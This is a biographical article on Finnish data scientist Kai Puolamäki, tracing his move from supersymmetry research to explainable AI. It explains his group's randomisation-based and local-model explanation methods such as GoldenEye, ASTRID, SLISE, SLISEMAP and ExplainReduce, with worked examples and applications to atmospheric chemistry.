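# Kai Puolamäki: his career and the development of his research on explainable AI

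## From theoretical physics to a professorship in Helsinki

Kai Puolamäki is a Finnish data scientist who trained as a theoretical physicist. He is professor of computer science and atmospheric sciences at the University of Helsinki, where he leads the Explorative Data Analysis research group. Much of the group's recent work concerns explainable AI (XAI), meaning methods that help people understand why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. The university's expert list, *Researchers specialised in artificial intelligence, data science and algorithms*, gives his fields as information retrieval, data mining, and data science and machine learning combined with atmospheric sciences.

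### The basic terms of explainable AI

Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its past loans. The network uses an applicant's income, debts and late payments to estimate the chance that the applicant will repay. The bank refuses everyone below 50 per cent, and an applicant with a score of 41 asks why. The bank's engineers may have no good answer, because the rule the network has learned consists of a huge number of parameters acting together. Puolamäki made the same point in *Data science interprets atmospheric particles and helps find the cleanest urban routes*, a University of Helsinki interview from his first year there. He said that the general principles of neural networks are familiar, but nobody can take in rules with millions of parameters. A model whose rules are too complex for a person to follow is called a black-box model, or a "closed-box" model in some of his group's papers.

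One way to answer the applicant is to build a surrogate model, also called a white-box model. This is a simple, readable model, such as a linear equation, that imitates the black box. For the refused applicant, the equation might start from 41, subtract four points for each further late payment and add one point for each extra thousand euros of yearly income. She can check this against her own papers. The equation is a local explanation, which describes how the black box behaves for one data item and items like it, and it could be badly wrong for a pensioner with no debts. A global explanation covers the whole dataset, in this case all the bank's past applicants, but a single equation short enough to read will seldom fit them all.

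These surrogates are post hoc because the bank builds them after training the network. They are also model-agnostic if they use only the network's inputs and outputs, so the bank could replace the network with a different kind of model and keep the same method of explanation. A surrogate imitates the network, and it is useful only if the imitation is close. Fidelity measures how well the explanation reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. If the network gives three similar applicants 41, 47 and 52 per cent and the surrogate gives them 42, 46 and 52, the average gap is two thirds of a point, and fidelity is high. Fidelity does not measure whether the network judges borrowers correctly. A faithful surrogate of a bad credit model reproduces its mistakes, which the applicant may need to see.

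### Particle physics, 1992–2001

Puolamäki came to these questions late, after training in physics. According to a list of physics doctorates at the University of Helsinki, he began his studies in 1992, took his master's degree in 1996 and defended his doctoral thesis on 5 January 2001, with Emidio Gabrielli as the opponent (the examiner who questions the candidate in public). The thesis was titled *Breaking of R-parity and supersymmetry in supersymmetric models*.

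Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry of nature that gives every known particle a partner whose spin differs by one half. If the symmetry were exact, the partners would weigh the same as the known particles and experiments would have found them, so it must be broken if it exists at all. R-parity is a sign, plus or minus, that separates ordinary particles from their partners. Puolamäki (2000), in *Higgs sector and R-parity breaking couplings*, gives the usual definition,

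$R = (-1)^{3(B-L)+2S}$,

where B is the baryon number (one third for a quark), L the lepton number (one for an electron or a neutrino) and S the spin. An electron has B = 0, L = 1 and S = ½, so the exponent is −2 and R is +1. Its partner has spin 0, the exponent is −3, and R is −1.

Physicists usually assume that R-parity is conserved because supersymmetric models otherwise allow interactions that would make the proton decay, which nobody has observed. Conservation also makes the lightest superpartner stable, and therefore a candidate for dark matter. Puolamäki's paper pointed out that the assumption is much stronger than the evidence requires. To keep the proton from decaying, it is enough to strongly suppress either the interactions that violate baryon number or those that violate lepton number. Huitu, Maalampi and Puolamäki (1997), in *Phenomenology of SUSY-models with spontaneously broken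 R-parity*, had already noted that the models are consistent without the assumption.

The 2000 paper analyses four models in which R-parity breaks spontaneously. In each, the sneutrino, the partner of the neutrino, has a non-zero value in empty space. Because the sneutrino carries lepton number, neither lepton number nor R-parity is conserved. Baryon number is still conserved, since no electrically neutral field carries it, and the proton therefore remains stable. The physical electron-like particles and neutrinos are then mixtures of ordinary particles and superpartners. Puolamäki derived formulas for their masses and showed that a few mixing angles determine all the couplings that break R-parity. In a general supersymmetric model, those couplings would be many free parameters.

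His address on that paper was the Helsinki Institute of Physics, which its *Annual Report 2001* (2001) describes as a national institute for theoretical physics that also coordinates Finnish research at CERN and other accelerator laboratories abroad. His closest collaborator there was Katri Huitu, who co-authored 14 of the 19 items that Puolamäki lists from before the thesis. Jukka Maalampi and Pran Pandita worked with the two of them on R-parity and left-right symmetric models, and Da-Xin Zhang and Homayun Hamidian worked with them on limits from rare processes and ways of breaking supersymmetry. Mariana Frank worked with Puolamäki and Hamidian on grand unified theories.

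### Helsinki University of Technology and Aalto University, 2001–2012

He left the field at once. In the month of his defence he started as a teaching researcher in the Laboratory of Computer and Information Science at Helsinki University of Technology, and his publication list up to 2012 has no particle physics after the thesis. Puolamäki, in *Biography*, dates his posts up to 2018, and on his homepage Puolamäki dates the full professorship:

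| Start | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | Teaching researcher | Helsinki University of Technology |
| January 2009 | Research coordinator | Helsinki University of Technology |
| August 2009 | Professor (pro tem), Department of Media Technology | Helsinki University of Technology, then Aalto University |
| August 2010 | Chief research scientist | Aalto University |
| August 2012 | Research coordinator | Aalto University |
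| December 2012 | Research post; director of the Brain Work Research Centre, November 2014 to December 2015 | Finnish Institute of Occupational Health |
| September 2017 | Professor of practice in artificial intelligence | Aalto University |
| September 2018 | Associate professor of computer science and atmospheric sciences | University of Helsinki |
| September 2023 | Full professor of computer science and atmospheric sciences | University of Helsinki |

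His biography uses the name Aalto for the whole period from 2001 to 2012, which is slightly misleading. Aalto University was formed in 2010, in the middle of his year as temporary professor, when Helsinki University of Technology merged with two other Helsinki institutions. He therefore spent about nine of those twelve years at Helsinki University of Technology. One of his technical reports was published under the old name in December 2009, and another under the new name in May 2010.

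Puolamäki's change of subject took time to show in print. Between his thesis and 2003, he listed only laboratory reports and some expert statements on internet law. In 2003, he presented a poster with Jarkko Salojärvi and Samuel Kaski on using eye movements to tell which texts a reader finds relevant. He belonged to two groups in these years, one led by Kaski, who works on machine learning, and the other by Heikki Mannila, a data-mining researcher. By 2012 he had about twenty listed items with Kaski, mostly on eye movements and user preferences, and nine with Mannila, several of them on fossil and ecological data. He regularly worked with Mikael Fortelius on palaeontology. Sami Hanhijärvi and Gemma Garriga worked with him on randomisation, the controlled shuffling of data, which later contributed to his work on explanation. Jefrey Lijffijt and Panagiotis Papapetrou joined him towards the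 end of the period.

In his last years at Aalto, Puolamäki led a group called Data Mining: Theory and Applications. He also belonged to Algodan, a Finnish Centre of Excellence in algorithmic data analysis. He taught a postgraduate course on information visualisation every year from 2001 to 2008, and a bachelor's course on the basic principles of machine learning in 2007 and 2008. An archived homepage from the time shows that he already held the title of docent, often translated as adjunct professor, in information and computer science. He holds the same title in computer science at the University of Helsinki.

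Outside the university, Puolamäki co-founded the energy-saving company Enespa in 1999 and chaired its board until 2004. He also sat on the board of the civil-rights group Electronic Frontier Finland from 2002 to 2005.

### Occupational health and a year back at Aalto, 2012–2018

In December 2012 Puolamäki moved to the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health, a public research institute. For a little over a year he directed its Brain Work Research Centre, which studied work that consists mainly of thinking and handling information. During this period he published with Benjamin Cowley and Lauri Ahonen on bodily signals recorded from people working in pairs, and with Kristian Lukander and Miika Toivanen on wearable gaze tracking, which in a way continued what he had begun with Kaski.

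Two grants from the Academy of Finland, the state research funder, matter more for his later work. *Research*, his current group's web page at the University of Helsinki, describes both. Human-guided data analysis (2015–2019) was meant to give non-experts more control over how they search large datasets, and one of its two test cases used data from the occupational health institute. Structure from randomization (2018–2019) used controlled perturbations of data to test significance and to make machine-learning algorithms transparent. Transparency of algorithms was therefore a stated aim of his, within a project on statistics, before he had a permanent chair. His main partners in the work on data exploration were Andreas Henelius and Emilia Oikarinen, together with Lijffijt, Bo Kang and Tijl De Bie.

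Puolamäki returned to Aalto in September 2017 for one year as a professor of practice, a title that universities generally give to people with substantial experience outside academia. His Aalto University staff page still gives him that title, although it lists him as a visitor.

### The chair in Helsinki

Puolamäki joined the University of Helsinki as a tenure-track associate professor in September 2018. He was promoted to full professor in September 2023, although his biography dates his "current position" from September 2018.

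The post spans the subjects of two departments. Puolamäki explains that atmospheric scientists collect many measurements and produce still more data with their simulations, and somebody has to work out what to do with the data. One of his first examples, in the interview with the University of Helsinki, was MegaSense, a project on measuring air quality. Sensors around a city differ in precision and in what they measure, and data scientists have to combine their readings into one reliable picture, which residents could then use to choose cleaner routes. He also stressed that data scientists cannot do this alone, because only the specialists know what is essential in the data. In *About me*, he writes that "Computation is the new common language for sciences, just like mathematics", and counts bringing computational methods into other fields among his main interests. He has taught an introduction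 to machine learning in Helsinki since 2019 and a version for atmospheric and Earth system researchers since 2020.

Four organisations besides the computer science department appear regularly in connection with his work, and their names are easy to confuse.

During his first Aalto period, Puolamäki led a group in the algorithmic data analysis programme of the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), a joint research unit of Aalto University and the University of Helsinki. He was HIIT's vice director from March 2018 to October 2020, starting while at Aalto and staying on after he changed universities. His present group is still affiliated with HIIT.

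The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is larger and newer. Aalto, the University of Helsinki and VTT, the state-owned technical research centre, founded it, and Kaski became its director. FCAI announced at the time that it would receive funding from January 2019 as a "flagship", the Academy of Finland's label for large centres that join research with business and public bodies. The planned budget was 250 million euros over eight years. Little of that was flagship money; FCAI put the Academy's share for the second term at just over 11 million. FCAI's research programme aims to develop AI that needs less data and that people can trust and understand. Puolamäki's group is a member and works on tools for AI-assisted decisions, design and modelling. He also joined six other professors from the two universities in a project to develop white-box AI for companies' own experts, which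 Kaski led from 2019 to 2021 and a technology-industry foundation funded.

FCAI's flagship term runs out at the end of 2026. The Research Council of Finland (Suomen Akatemia in Finnish, and formerly the Academy of Finland in English) planned a new round, to start by 1 January 2027 and open to both old flagships and new consortia (*New RCF call for applications for Finnish Flagships being prepared for 2026*, 2025). It then chose six flagships (Suomen Akatemia, 2026). The one on AI expertise is FCAI-X, which succeeds FCAI and is coordinated by Aalto (Aalto University, *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa*, November 2026).

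The atmospheric half of the professorship is at the University of Helsinki's Institute for Atmospheric and Earth System Research (INAR). Markku Kulmala, an aerosol physicist, has directed the institute since October 2017, according to his university *Personal profile*. Puolamäki's group works there on data analysis and machine learning for atmospheric science. A typical example of the group's work in chemistry is his 2025 paper with Rashid Valiev, Patrick Rinke, Theo Kurtén and others, which uses machine learning to predict how fast pairs of reactive molecular fragments change their spin state.

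Puolamäki's work combines explainable AI and atmospheric science most directly in VILMA (Virtual laboratory for molecular level atmospheric transformations), a Centre of Excellence under an Academy of Finland programme for 2022–2029. His group is the centre's AI group. The centre plans to build digital twins, which are computer models of particular physical systems, for the processes that form aerosols (fine particles suspended in air) and the instruments that measure them. The twins combine measured data, physical and chemical simulations and probabilistic AI models. A chemist who uses such a twin needs to know why it makes a prediction and how far to trust it. The group's task is therefore to develop explanation and visualisation tools for studying and building the twins, and to quantify the uncertainty in the data, models and predictions.

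Some of the people who developed the explanation methods are old colleagues of Puolamäki. Anton Björklund was first author of two of the group's 2023 papers, according to BibTeX records from dblp, a computer science bibliography. He wrote one, on explaining black-box models with real data, with Henelius, Oikarinen, Kimmo Kallonen and Puolamäki, and the other with Jarmo Mäkelä and Puolamäki. By 2025, Lauri Seppäläinen, Arash Jamshidi, Katsiaryna Haitsiukevich and Hoang Phuc Hau Luu had also become co-authors, with a paper on when to stop training a model.

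## Randomisation and exploratory analysis as the roots of the explanation work

The group's explanation methods draw on two older lines of research, randomisation and exploratory data analysis. Randomisation shuffles data in a controlled way to show which structure in the data a result depends on. Exploratory data analysis looks for unexpected patterns without a hypothesis fixed in advance. Puolamäki worked on both before he applied them to machine-learning models, and both use constraints on what a shuffle may change.

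### Testing a pattern by shuffling

Suppose a palaeontologist has a table of 40 fossil sites and finds two species together at 12 of them. Both species are common, so they would share some sites by chance. To find out how many, she keeps each species' number of sites fixed, picks the sites at random and counts the shared ones. She does this 999 times, and 19 of the random tables have 12 or more shared sites. The p-value, which estimates how often random placement alone would produce 12 or more shared sites, is (1 + 19)/(1 + 999) = 0.02.

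That figure depends on the rules of the shuffle. Some sites are rich in fossils and contain nearly every species, so most pairs of species occur together there. If the palaeontologist also keeps the number of species at each site fixed, her shuffled tables have rich sites too, and 12 shared sites may be ordinary. Each constraint becomes part of the null hypothesis, the account of the data that she is trying to reject, so a pattern is interesting only if the constraints do not already produce it.

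The publication list that Puolamäki kept at Aalto University includes several works on such methods. He wrote with Hanhijärvi and Garriga on randomising graphs and on testing many patterns at once. *Tell me something I don't know*, a 2009 conference paper he wrote with five co-authors, is about randomisation. A 2010 report with Lijffijt, Papapetrou and Niko Vuokko concerns the smallest set of constraints that explains a dataset.

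### Telling the computer what is already known

Puolamäki used weather data to explain the same wish in his interview with the University of Helsinki. A data-mining system might first point out the regular variation over the year, which is correct but useless to an atmospheric scientist. He wanted experts to be able to teach the computer such known effects, so that it could look for what those effects don't explain.

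A scientist can add a known effect to the analysis as a constraint. For example, she might have thirty years of daily temperatures and start from the null hypothesis that any temperature could have fallen on any day. The system shuffles all the values freely, which removes the seasons, so the largest difference between the real data and the shuffled data is the contrast between January and July. She marks the annual cycle as known, and the system then shuffles January temperatures only among Januaries and July temperatures only among Julys. Every shuffled dataset now has the annual cycle, so it no longer stands out. The largest remaining difference might be that cold days come in long runs, or that recent Januaries are warmer than early ones. She can mark that as known too, and continue.

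The project Human-guided data analysis (2015–2019) started from this formulation. The group's research page at the University of Helsinki describes it as exploration in terms of significance testing and constraints on null hypotheses. One of its test cases was a prototype for doctors to study patient data. Doctors are natural users because they know a lot about their patients but few of them are data analysts. However, a system that explores data this way picks the largest departure out of thousands, so it will always find something, and an ordinary p-value will overstate its significance. Puolamäki's work on testing many patterns at once deals with this kind of problem.

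Expert knowledge also mattered in an earlier collaboration. In 2010, Jussi Eronen, Puolamäki, Fortelius and four colleagues published two papers that estimate a region's rainfall from its large plant-eating mammals. Plants in dry country tend to be tough and gritty, and the animals that eat them tend to have high-crowned teeth, which take longer to wear down. The first paper used present-day communities, for which rainfall records exist, and the second used fossils. Estimates for sites that are millions of years old can't be checked against rainfall records, so a palaeontologist has to judge whether the relation between animals and rain still held there, which is hard to do without seeing what the relation is.

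### From patterns to models

After a shuffle, an analyst can recompute the output of a classifier instead of a count of shared sites. A classifier is a model that assigns each row of a dataset to a class. In his 2001 paper on random forests, which combine many decision trees, Leo Breiman shuffled the values of one attribute (a column, such as income) and measured how much worse the predictions became. *Explaining Random Forest Predictions with Association* lists later work by Henelius and Puolamäki among the developments of this idea.

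Breiman's measure ranks attributes one at a time and does not show whether a classifier uses two of them separately or together. In 2010 Markus Ojala and Garriga, both co-authors of Puolamäki's, tested whether a classifier uses any interactions between attributes by shuffling every attribute separately within each class. Their test gives a single yes-or-no result for the whole dataset. In 2014 Henelius, Puolamäki and Papapetrou, with Henrik Boström and Lars Asker, published GoldenEye, an algorithm that also finds which attributes the classifier uses together.

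*Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions* (Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen, 2016) defines the GoldenEye shuffle by two rules. A value may move only to another row of the same class, and attributes in the same group must move together. The class plays the role that the month played in the weather example. Shuffling within classes preserves each attribute's relationship with the class and breaks only the links between attributes in different groups.

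A classifier takes two binary attributes, A and B, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The dataset has eight rows, two for each combination of values, and every label matches the classifier's prediction. Class 0 contains the rows 00, 00, 11 and 11. If the analyst shuffles A alone within this class, each row is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1, so a 00 row becomes 10 half the time and its prediction changes. The same happens in class 1, so on average half of all predictions change. If the analyst instead shuffles A and B together, every row receives a complete pair from its own class, and no prediction changes. The classifier therefore uses A and B jointly.

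Other rules applied to the same eight rows show how much this result reveals. The table gives the average share of predictions that change:

| The model outputs 1 when | A shuffled over the whole dataset | A shuffled alone within each predicted class | A and B shuffled together within each predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one of A and B is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and B are equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
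| A is 1, whatever B is | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B are both 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0 |

Shuffling A over the whole dataset, as Breiman did, gives one half both for the model that needs A and B together and for the model that uses only A. Shuffling within classes distinguishes these two models, but it cannot distinguish "exactly one is 1" from "A and B are equal", although those models disagree on every row. Randomisation therefore shows which attributes matter together but not the form of the rule. The effect of joint use can also be small, as in the last row of the table, where an analyst who ignores changes below one in ten would conclude that the model treats A and B separately.

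With more than a few attributes, nobody can try every grouping by hand. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) describes a step-by-step search that uses this kind of shuffle:

1. Record the model's predictions on the original data, and put all the attributes in one group.
2. Take one attribute out of the group and shuffle it over the whole dataset. Shuffle the attributes still in the group together, within each predicted class.
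3. Run the model again and compute the fidelity, here the share of predictions that stay the same.
4. Repeat this for every attribute in the group, and remove for good the one whose removal lowers fidelity least.
5. Continue until any further removal would push fidelity below a chosen threshold. The attributes that remain form a group.

If the example also has a third attribute, which the model ignores, removing it leaves fidelity at 1, while removing A or B lowers fidelity to about 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the search therefore removes only the third attribute and then stops, leaving A and B as a group.

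Henelius, Puolamäki and their co-authors tested GoldenEye on two synthetic and 26 real datasets, using classifiers from 15 learning algorithms, and it found groups of interacting attributes for the different classifiers. The groups could also be used to compare classifiers by how similar they were on one dataset and by how much each kind relied on interactions in general. The groups can be checked directly only on the synthetic datasets, because the true interactions in real data are generally unknown. Boström and Asker were working on a Stockholm University project on detecting the effects of drugs. Two medicines that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination, and the team turned to such interactions in 2015.

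### Structure in the data, or only in the model

GoldenEye examines a classifier that has already been trained, so its results include any accidental patterns the classifier picked up from its training data. Including them is right for explaining the model, but it misleads someone who wants to learn about the world. The successor method, ASTRID (automatic structure identification), is meant for that second purpose. It shuffles the training data, trains a new classifier on the result and measures its accuracy on separate, unshuffled test data. If the new classifier does as well as the original, the links that the shuffle broke were unnecessary for that accuracy.

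In mathematical terms, ASTRID tests whether the attributes X, given the class C, follow a distribution that splits into independent factors,

$P(X \mid C) = \prod_{S \in \mathcal{S}} P(X_S \mid C)$,

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the grouping and $X_S$ the attributes in one group. The p-value comes from the same formula as in the fossil example, with accuracy in place of shared sites and 250 shuffles. The method then looks for the finest grouping that the test does not reject at the 5 per cent level. Fifteen attributes allow about 1.4 billion groupings. ASTRID first orders the attributes by splitting them off one at a time and then looks for the best places to cut the ordered list, so it needs to evaluate only 134. The shortcut is exact if breaking a true group always lowers accuracy, which the method assumes and which holds only approximately in practice.

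Henelius and colleagues tested ASTRID on 1,000 synthetic data points with four attributes. Attributes 1 and 2 were informative only as a pair, attribute 3 was somewhat informative by itself, and attribute 4 was noise. A support vector machine classifier had an accuracy of 0.904 on the original data. Its average accuracy was 0.899 after shuffles that kept attributes 1 and 2 together and 0.738 after shuffles that separated them. A random forest gave nearly the same result, and ASTRID found the correct grouping with both classifiers. With naive Bayes, which treats attributes as independent given the class, accuracy stayed at 0.756 whatever the shuffle, and ASTRID wrongly reported four separate attributes. A grouping may therefore pass ASTRID's test only because the classifier could not use an interaction between attributes.

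Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2017), in *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets*, presented ASTRID explicitly as a way to interpret black-box models and ran it on ten public datasets. If ASTRID finds as many groups of attributes as there are attributes, the classifier uses no interactions, while a few large groups mean that it uses many.

| Dataset | Attributes | Groups, SVM | Groups, random forest |
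|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Credit card applications | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 33 | 16 |
| Vehicle silhouettes | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Spoken vowels | 13 | 3 | 3 |

The interactions found in this way depend partly on the classifier, since the SVM and the random forest learned from the same chess positions but differed in their interactions. The groupings also vary from run to run. In the 2016 paper, with the same numbers of shuffles, the random forest had 12 groups on the chess data instead of 16, and six on the vehicles instead of three. Henelius and colleagues warn that ASTRID is a randomised algorithm whose groupings are not necessarily unique.

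The task in the congressional data is to tell Republicans from Democrats by their votes on 16 issues. The SVM used seven issues separately, including education spending and immigration, and nine jointly, including crime, the MX missile and aid to the Nicaraguan contras. The authors interpreted the group of nine as roughly military and foreign policy together with economic and social questions. That description is broad, and the grouping doesn't show how the SVM combines the nine votes.

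Statistical significance can also make a small effect look important. On the credit card data, separating all 15 attributes lowered the SVM's accuracy from 0.871 to 0.847. ASTRID rejects that grouping, but Henelius and colleagues point out that such a small drop may have little practical relevance. They also used the credit data to show that shuffling can anonymise records. With the attributes in five groups, only 0.1 per cent of the original rows stayed intact on average, and accuracy fell only to 0.867. However, this measure overstates the anonymity, because one of the five groups holds nine attributes that are always shuffled together. Anyone who knew those nine facts about an applicant could still find them together in one row.

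The project Structure from randomization (2018–2019) combined the statistical work with the work on models. According to the group's page at the University of Helsinki, it was also meant to explore the "model space" of machine-learning algorithms, using data relevant to working life.

A grouping could show the refused loan applicant described earlier that the bank's network uses income and late payments together, but not whether a higher income makes up for a late payment, or how much higher it would have to be. She needs a formula to work that out, and the group's later methods, SLISE and SLISEMAP, were designed to provide one.

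## Explaining models with many simple local models

Between 2019 and 2025, Puolamäki's group in Helsinki published four methods that explain a black-box model with short, readable equations. For a refused loan applicant, for example, SLISE produces one equation that explains her case. SLISEMAP and its faster variant SLIPMAP produce equations for all the applicants and draw a map of them. ExplainReduce picks a few equations that can represent the rest.

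### SLISE: one equation from real data

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. To explain the applicant's score, LIME makes thousands of artificial applicants by randomly changing her income, debts and late payments. It runs the bank's network on each of them and fits a linear equation to the scores, giving most weight to those who resemble her. Some of these applicants could not exist, such as someone with thirty late payments on a loan from last month. The network's training data included nobody like that, so its score for such a person is more or less arbitrary, but the equation still depends on it.

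SLISE, which Björklund, Henelius, Oikarinen, Kallonen and Puolamäki introduced in 2019, uses only real data. *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) shows why this matters with a dataset whose points lie in two narrow bands separated by an empty gap. Two models can classify every real point identically but disagree about points in the gap. A method that samples points there may explain the two models differently, and may report that an attribute matters when no real point supports this. In particle physics, Kallonen's field, a randomly altered collision can violate the conservation of energy.

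SLISE looks for a linear equation that passes exactly through the item in question and fits as many other items as possible within a set error, ε. It does so by minimising

$\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\varepsilon^2 - r_i^2)\left(\frac{r_i^2}{n} - \varepsilon^2\right) + \lambda_1\|\alpha\|_1 + \lambda_2\|\alpha\|_2$,

where n is the number of items, $r_i$ is the gap between the black box and the equation for item i, and α holds the equation's coefficients. H is 1 if the gap is within ε and 0 otherwise, so an item outside the tolerance adds nothing and an item inside lowers the sum by almost ε². Suppose there are 100 applicants and ε is 1. An equation that fits 60 of them with an error of 0.9 each scores 60 × (0.0081 − 1) = −59.5, and one that fits 50 of them perfectly scores −50, so the first wins. Because of the division by n, one more item inside the tolerance always counts for at least as much as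 any improvement in the fit of the others. The λ₁ term pushes unimportant coefficients to zero, which keeps the equation short.

Finding the best equation exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. SLISE starts with a smoothed, easy version of the problem and gradually sharpens the cut-off at ε, starting each step from the previous solution. It usually finds a large subset of items, but is not guaranteed to find the largest.

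The paper's most convincing test used a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. For an image of a 2, SLISE gave heavy weight to the horizontal stroke at the bottom. Björklund and colleagues then drew an image containing only that stroke, and the network assigned it a 66.3 per cent probability of being a 2. The explanation had predicted how the network would treat an image unlike any in the dataset. SLISE was less reliable when a dataset had few items relative to its number of attributes. On the digits and on a small dataset of cars, repeated runs ranked the attributes in noticeably different orders.

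### SLISEMAP: a map of explanations

*SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022) fits a local model to every item and at the same time computes an embedding, which places the items as points on a plane so that items explained by the same simple model lie close together. The embedding gives an overview that a large set of separate equations does not.

Their first example has 99 items with four attributes each, all drawn at random from a normal distribution. The black box returns the largest of the first three attributes and ignores the fourth. An ordinary embedding uses only the attributes, which are random, so it shows a shapeless cloud. SLISEMAP shows three clusters. In one cluster, the first attribute is always the largest of the three, and the local model outputs that attribute. The other two clusters have the same rule for the second and third attributes. Someone who didn't know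 how the black box works could infer from these three rules that it takes a maximum.

SLISEMAP finds the models and the positions together by minimising

$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\, l(g_i(x_j), y_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{e^{-D_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{-D_{ik}}}$.

Here $g_i$ is the local model of item i, $y_j$ is the black box's output for item j, and l measures the error when $g_i$ predicts that output. $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the two items on the map, and $G_i$ is a penalty that keeps the local model simple. The weights $W_{ij}$ for each item i add up to 1 and fall quickly with distance. On a map of three items, with the other two at distances 1 and 5 from the first, the weights for the first item's model would be 0.73 for the item itself, 0.27 for the near one and 0.005 for the far one. Moving two items closer together gives each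 more weight in the other's model, which lowers the loss only if the models predict the black box's output well for both items.

Without a further rule, SLISEMAP could push all the items infinitely far apart and give each its own equation, which would fit perfectly but be useless. The method prevents this by fixing the radius of the map, the root mean square distance of the points from the centre. Suppose the 99 items form three tight clusters of 33 at the corners of an equilateral triangle. At the default radius of 3.5, the corners are about 6.1 apart, and an item's own cluster gets 99.5 per cent of its weight. At a radius of 1, the share falls to 74 per cent, so items in the other clusters have more influence on the equation even though it can't fit them. At a radius of zero, all the items count equally and the whole dataset has a single equation. Björklund and colleagues found that radii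 between 3 and 4 worked well on all their datasets.

They also compared SLISEMAP with other methods that produce linear explanations, including SHAP (2017), which credits each attribute with the difference its present value makes. Besides the error on the item itself, they measured coverage, here the share of all items that an average local model reproduces within a set error. They chose the limit so that one linear model for the whole dataset covers 30 per cent. These are the results for 1,000 air-quality measurements:

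| Method | Mean squared error on the explained item | Coverage | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLISE | 0.00 | 0.35 | 768 |
| SLISEMAP | 0.00 | 0.26 | 139 |
| SHAP | 0.01 | 0.08 | 446 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.09 | 3,786 |
| LIME without grouping values into ranges | 0.09 | 0.26 | 80 |
| One linear model for all items | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

LIME did worse on the items it was explaining than a single equation for the whole dataset, because LIME does not require its equation to match the black box at the item being explained. SLISE has the best coverage, which is what it maximises. SLISEMAP has lower coverage because it also has to produce a map.

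SLISEMAP checks every local model against every item, so doubling the data quadruples the work. Björklund, Seppäläinen and Puolamäki addressed this in 2024 with SLIPMAP, which uses a fixed and much smaller number of local models, tied to "prototypes", and assigns each item to one of them. With 10,000 items and 50 prototypes, SLIPMAP needs 500,000 checks instead of 100 million. According to the software's description, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *slisemap* page, SLIPMAP's time and memory use grow linearly with the amount of data, and the SLIPMAP paper won a best paper award at that year's Intelligent Data Analysis conference.

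### Vapour pressure and particle formation

In *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data* (2023), Seppäläinen, Björklund and colleagues applied SLISEMAP to 31,637 organic molecules that matter in the atmosphere. The target, saturation vapour pressure, indicates whether a molecule tends to stay in the gas or condense. The black box was a quantum-chemical calculation of that pressure, and the attributes were countable features such as carbon atoms and functional groups (small groups of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves).

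The researchers divided the local models into seven clusters. The most negative coefficients generally belonged to four functional groups, among them hydroxyl and carboxylic acid, which form hydrogen bonds and so hold molecules in the liquid. One cluster of 1,686 molecules had a median pressure of 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ millibars and far more carboxylic acid groups than another cluster of 1,862, whose median pressure was about 2,700 times higher. Chemists already knew this effect of hydrogen bonds, so the result is mainly evidence that the equations make chemical sense. Seppäläinen and colleagues got a similar result for a classifier that separates two kinds of particle jet, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons leave in a collider. The local models matched the theory, but they differed in strength between groups of jets in a way that was new to the researchers, who could justify it afterwards.

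Molecules with low vapour pressure help new particles form in the air, a process that VILMA aims to reproduce in its digital twins. Local models could help chemists check these twins. If a local model indicated that carboxylic acid groups raise vapour pressure, a chemist would suspect a fault in the twin.

The paper also tested how stable the maps are by repeating the analysis on different samples of the data. The overall set of local models stayed much the same, but individual molecules often had different neighbours on the new map. A molecule that several local models fit about equally well can end up in any of several places.

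### ExplainReduce: a few models for the whole dataset

If many local models fit the same item, most of them are unnecessary. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with a large set of local models from any method, such as LIME or SLISEMAP, and selects a small number of them. It then assigns each item to the selected model that fits it best. Together, the selected models serve as a global explanation.

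Coverage has a slightly different meaning here. It is the share of items for which at least one of the selected models is good enough:

$C(S, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\left\{ j : \min_{i \in S} \ell(g_i(x_j), \hat{y}_j) \le \varepsilon \right\}\right|$,

where S is the selected set, $\hat{y}_j$ the black box's output for item j and ε the largest acceptable loss.

In the example of the 99 random items, SLISEMAP produces 99 local models, but they consist of three rules, each repeated about 33 times. The first rule, "output the first attribute", is exactly right when the first attribute is the largest of the three, as it is for about a third of the items. Adding the rule for the second attribute raises coverage to about two thirds, and the third rule covers the rest. Allowing a small error changes little. With a tolerance of 0.1, the first rule covers about 36 items instead of 33, because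 in a few cases the first attribute is only just below the largest.

ExplainReduce makes its selection with a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each remaining local model, count how many items it would cover that the set does not cover yet.
3. Add the model with the highest count.
4. Repeat until the set has k models.

Once the first rule is in the set, its 32 or so copies would add nothing, so the algorithm moves on to another rule. But it can still miss the best set. Suppose model A covers items 1, 2, 3 and 4, model B covers 1, 2 and 5, and model C covers 3, 4 and 6. When choosing two models, the algorithm takes A first and ends up covering five items, although B and C together cover all six.

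A theorem from 1978 limits the damage. The best possible set of k models covers some number of items, and at any step the greedy set falls short of that number by some gap. The k best models could close the whole gap between them, so at least one of them closes a k-th of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the gap. After k steps, coverage is at least

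$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k \ge 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.632$

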